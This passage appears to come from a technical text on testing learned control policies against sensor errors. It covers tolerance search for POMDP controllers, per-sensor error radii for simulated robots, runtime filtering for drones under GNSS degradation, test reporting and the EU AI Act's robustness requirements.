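Engineers often don't know how inaccurate a finished policy's sensors will become, but they can work out how inaccurate the sensors could get before performance becomes unacceptable. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* for partially observable problems, where each observation has a known probability in each state. Their policies are *finite-state controllers*, which have a fixed set of memory nodes, each with an action and a rule for choosing the next node after each observation.

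The designer chooses the largest acceptable loss of value. The method then finds the largest $\delta$ for which the loss stays within that limit even if every observation probability shifts by up to $\delta$. This $\delta$ is a change in probability, not a distance like the perturbation radius $\epsilon$. For example, if a sensor recognises smooth sand 90% of the time, $\delta = 0.1$ allows that rate to drop to 80%.

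A larger $\delta$ gives the adversary more options, so the worst-case loss can never shrink as $\delta$ grows. The algorithm can therefore search by halving:

1. Compute the policy's value with the nominal observation probabilities.
2. Compute the worst-case loss at $\delta = 1$. If it is acceptable, return 1.
3. Otherwise, test the midpoint between the largest $\delta$ known to be acceptable (at first 0) and the smallest known to be unacceptable (at first 1).
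4. Repeat until the two are close enough, and return the acceptable one.

Narrowing the answer to within 0.0000001 takes 24 halvings of the search interval. Most of the computation goes into finding the worst-case loss. Kraske and colleagues split each time step into two half-steps. The state first changes with fixed probabilities, and the controller then receives an observation whose probability can lie anywhere within $\delta$ of its nominal value. Dynamic programming finds the most harmful observation probabilities. The largest test had about 1.5 million combinations of state, memory node and half-step, and took 31 minutes.

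This version lets the sensor's error probabilities vary with the controller's memory. A miscalibrated sensor would have fixed error probabilities, but that case is much harder to compute, and the program ran out of memory on some small problems. The easier version never overestimates the tolerance. For a simplified planetary rover with an acceptable loss of 10%, it gave a tolerance of 0.1006, compared with 0.1078 for the harder version.

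In a fuller version of the rover problem, the rover can take a short corridor that sand may block, or a longer route that is always open. With an acceptable loss of 20%, the tolerance was 0.2. Extra sensor errors get the rover stuck if the corridor is blocked, but only make it take the longer route more often if the corridor is passable.

Tolerances varied widely between problems. In Tiger, a standard problem where the player listens for a tiger behind one of two doors, a $\delta$ of 0.015 was enough to reduce the policy's value by a quarter. In RockSample, where a robot collects rocks of uncertain quality, the same relative loss required a $\delta$ of 0.71 on a 5 × 5 grid.

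Kraske and colleagues keep the transition probabilities fixed, so a single search doesn't test parameter uncertainty and observation perturbation together. To test both, a designer could repeat the search for each transition kernel in the model budget, with the same minimum value, and use the smallest result. Their method also assumes that observations with zero nominal probability stay impossible, so it doesn't cover a sensor that fails in an unforeseen way.

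Halving also works for a perturbation radius, since the worst-case cost can't fall as the radius grows. For the pole with $a$ between 1.1 and 1.3, a radius of 0.025 passes, 0.0375 fails and 0.03125 passes, and the search converges to 0.036. For a neural network, testers usually have to use an attack in place of the exact worst case, which gives only an upper limit on the tolerance because a stronger attack might succeed at a smaller radius.

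### Different radii for different sensors

A single radius sets the same error limit for every reading, although a height and a rotation speed have different units and affect the policy differently. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) tested a policy for the one-legged robot Hopper by adding a constant error to one reading at a time. Without errors, the policy earned a reward of 3,548. The table shows its mean reward for four of the eleven readings.

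| Reading with the error | Error of 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 3,283 | 2,169 | 1,501 | 1,094 |
| Torso angle | 3,581 | 3,576 | 3,469 | 3,584 |
| Torso rotation speed | 3,476 | 3,396 | 1,627 | 415 |
| Thigh joint speed | 3,580 | 3,484 | 3,373 | 2,896 |

An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle did no harm, while the same error in its rotation speed reduced the reward by almost 90%. Which reading matters most also depends on the size of the error, because the controller was most sensitive to errors in height at 0.2 and in rotation speed at 0.4. Chen and colleagues also point out that a robot about to fall is more sensitive to errors than a stable one.

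Their method gives each reading $i$ its own radius in each state $s$. The designer sets a tolerance $\beta$ for the loss in discounted reward, and the method looks for the widest radii that respect it. The exact problem is intractable, so Chen and colleagues solve an approximation, which gives

$$r_i(s) = \frac{c - |g_i(s)|}{m_i(s)}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the estimated harm per unit of a very small error, and $m_i$ reflects how quickly the harm accelerates as the error grows. The constant $c$ sets the overall scale. With $c = 0.5$ and $g_i = 0.1$, a reading with $m_i = 2$ has a radius of 0.2, and one with $m_i = 20$ has a radius of 0.02.

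The algorithm first runs the policy without errors to calculate $c$. During the test, it recomputes the radii at every step, an attack picks a false reading within them, and the policy acts on that reading. The table shows the largest loss under four attacks for HalfCheetah, the simulated runner. Without an attack, its policies earned between 331 and 422 in discounted reward.

| Training method | One radius, 0.1 | One radius, 0.2 | Tolerance $\beta = 20$ | Tolerance $\beta = 40$ |
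|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 253.5 | 399.2 | 17.2 | 34.2 |
| PPO with smoothness penalty | 1.4 | 11.6 | 4.2 | 22.4 |
| ATLA | 102.0 | 259.1 | 13.4 | 26.1 |
| WocaR | 8.8 | 44.4 | 19.9 | 44.4 |

A radius of 0.2 almost destroyed one policy's performance and barely affected another's, so the radius alone is a poor predictor of the damage. The tolerance was a better predictor, as the loss stayed within it in 37 of 48 cases (77%) across three robots, four training methods and four tolerances. Some failures were large, including three losses of more than 100 against a tolerance of 40.

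These radii show which sensors most need to be accurate, but they are a poor pass mark because the method chooses errors that each policy can roughly withstand. A fragile policy therefore gets an easier test. Engineers still have to compare each radius with the real sensor's error.

Measuring only lost reward can also miss safety problems. In Liu and colleagues' Car-Run task, false readings raised the car's reward, so they would count as harmless by this measure. A safety test would need to apply the same calculation to cost.

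### Correcting readings during operation

If a policy tolerates less error than its sensor produces, designers can put a filter between the sensor and the policy. Zongo and Wei (2026) tested this in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, using a simulation of about 65 delivery drones per episode on crossing and merging routes. Each second, a learned policy selects whether a drone slows down, holds its speed or speeds up. Two drones coming within 100 metres of each other counts as a near-collision. The policy was trained with accurate positions, but satellite navigation is often unreliable among tall buildings.

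At full degradation, each horizontal coordinate could be wrong by up to 60 metres and the speed by up to 2 metres per second. The filter assumes a fixed share of these errors, which was 70% in the main test, or 42 metres per coordinate. It shifts the assumed positions of each pair of drones towards each other by that amount and picks the speeds at which they would approach fastest. The policy then acts on these pessimistic values without retraining.

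| Degradation of the signal | Near-collisions per episode, no filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Averaged over all the levels tested, the near-collision rate fell from 0.24 to 0.02. With a clean signal, however, the filter led to about eight near-collisions in 100 episodes instead of two. Chance could explain part of that rise. False alarms are also a likely cause, since a filter that assumed full degradation raised the rate with clean signals too. A filter that assumed only 10% degradation gave little protection once the real degradation reached 25%.

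The filter also assumes headings are correct. Zongo and Wei warn that an attacker who could falsify them might make a head-on approach look like a crossing. The printed formula is also flawed because it can move the drones' positions past each other, so two drones observed 10 metres apart along one axis come out 74 metres apart.

Zongo and Wei compared this observation filter with a barrier function that used the same pessimistic positions to override the policy's actions. The barrier function hardly reduced near-collisions. They attribute this to it looking only one second ahead, which disrupts manoeuvres that the policy has learned to carry out over many steps. They note that an action filter can offer a formal guarantee, while the observation filter depends on the policy responding well. In this test, however, near-collisions continued even though an action that met the barrier condition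 was almost always available, so the assumptions behind such a guarantee can't have held.

### What a test report should contain

A test report should give cost as well as reward. If the safety limit applies at every step, the report should give the worst run as well as the average. It should also include results from tests without parameter or observation errors, since a filter or a cautious policy can do worse in normal conditions.

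Results for random and worst-case errors should be reported separately. Tests with random errors estimate how often failures occur, though 100 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of about 3%. For worst-case tests, the report should list the attacks used and the information about the policy available to each.

The report should give the radius for each sensor in physical units and show results at several radii, up to the first failure. It should also compare those radii with real sensor errors, including constant offsets, delays, missing readings and errors that persist from one step to the next. For example, if the pole's sensor has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.012, a radius of 0.036 covers 99.7% of readings. But if the errors are independent, about 42% of 200-step runs contain at least one reading outside that radius.

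For the pole, the main entries could look like this:

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety limit | lean of at most 0.05 at every step |
| Model budget | $a$ between 1.1 and 1.3 |
| Reading budget | error of at most 0.036 at every step |
| Random errors within the budget, $a = 1.3$ | typical lean of 0.023 |
| Worst-case errors within the budget, $a = 1.3$ | lean of up to 0.0495, starting upright |
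| First failure found | error of 0.04 with $a = 1.3$, lean of 0.055 |

Judging by the random result alone, the pole would seem to have more than half its margin left, but in the worst case it has almost none. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez add that every real-world application needs a way for a person to intervene, so the report should also record whether anyone has tested the emergency stop.

### The EU AI Act

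In the European Union, some of these checks will become a legal duty. Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, guard against data poisoning, which corrupts the training record, and adversarial examples, which corrupt the readings. The article doesn't set a radius or an error budget. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components in transport and in robot-assisted surgery among its high-risk examples. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the July 2026 amendments apply the high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products such as medical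 devices and lifts. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* points out that the amendments treat machinery differently, so the 2028 date may not apply to industrial robots. The technical standards for compliance are still to come, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

### Can the requirement be too strict?

A controller that has to withstand the worst readings under the worst model may be too cautious to use. Zongo and Wei acknowledge that their filter makes drones slow down earlier and more often than necessary, which could lengthen flights and reduce the traffic an area can handle. They didn't measure these effects. In Liu and colleagues' Drone-Circle task, training against worst-case readings cut the policy's reward by about half.

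Much of this drawback depends on the radius, which designers can match to where the machine will work. Zongo and Wei suggest assuming 70% to 100% degradation among tall buildings and 40% to 50% in suburbs. If no controller can pass the test, as with the pole when its sensor can be wrong by 0.05, relaxing the test wouldn't make the machine safer.

The objection is stronger against joint tests, since the worst model and the worst readings may seldom occur together. A designer with good statistics could require safety in all but one run in 10,000 instead of in every case. But the two errors often share a cause. Heavy rain, for instance, both makes a road slippery and blurs a car's camera. If each error exceeds its budget in 1% of runs, both exceed it in 0.01% of runs if they are independent, but in up to 1% if rain causes both.
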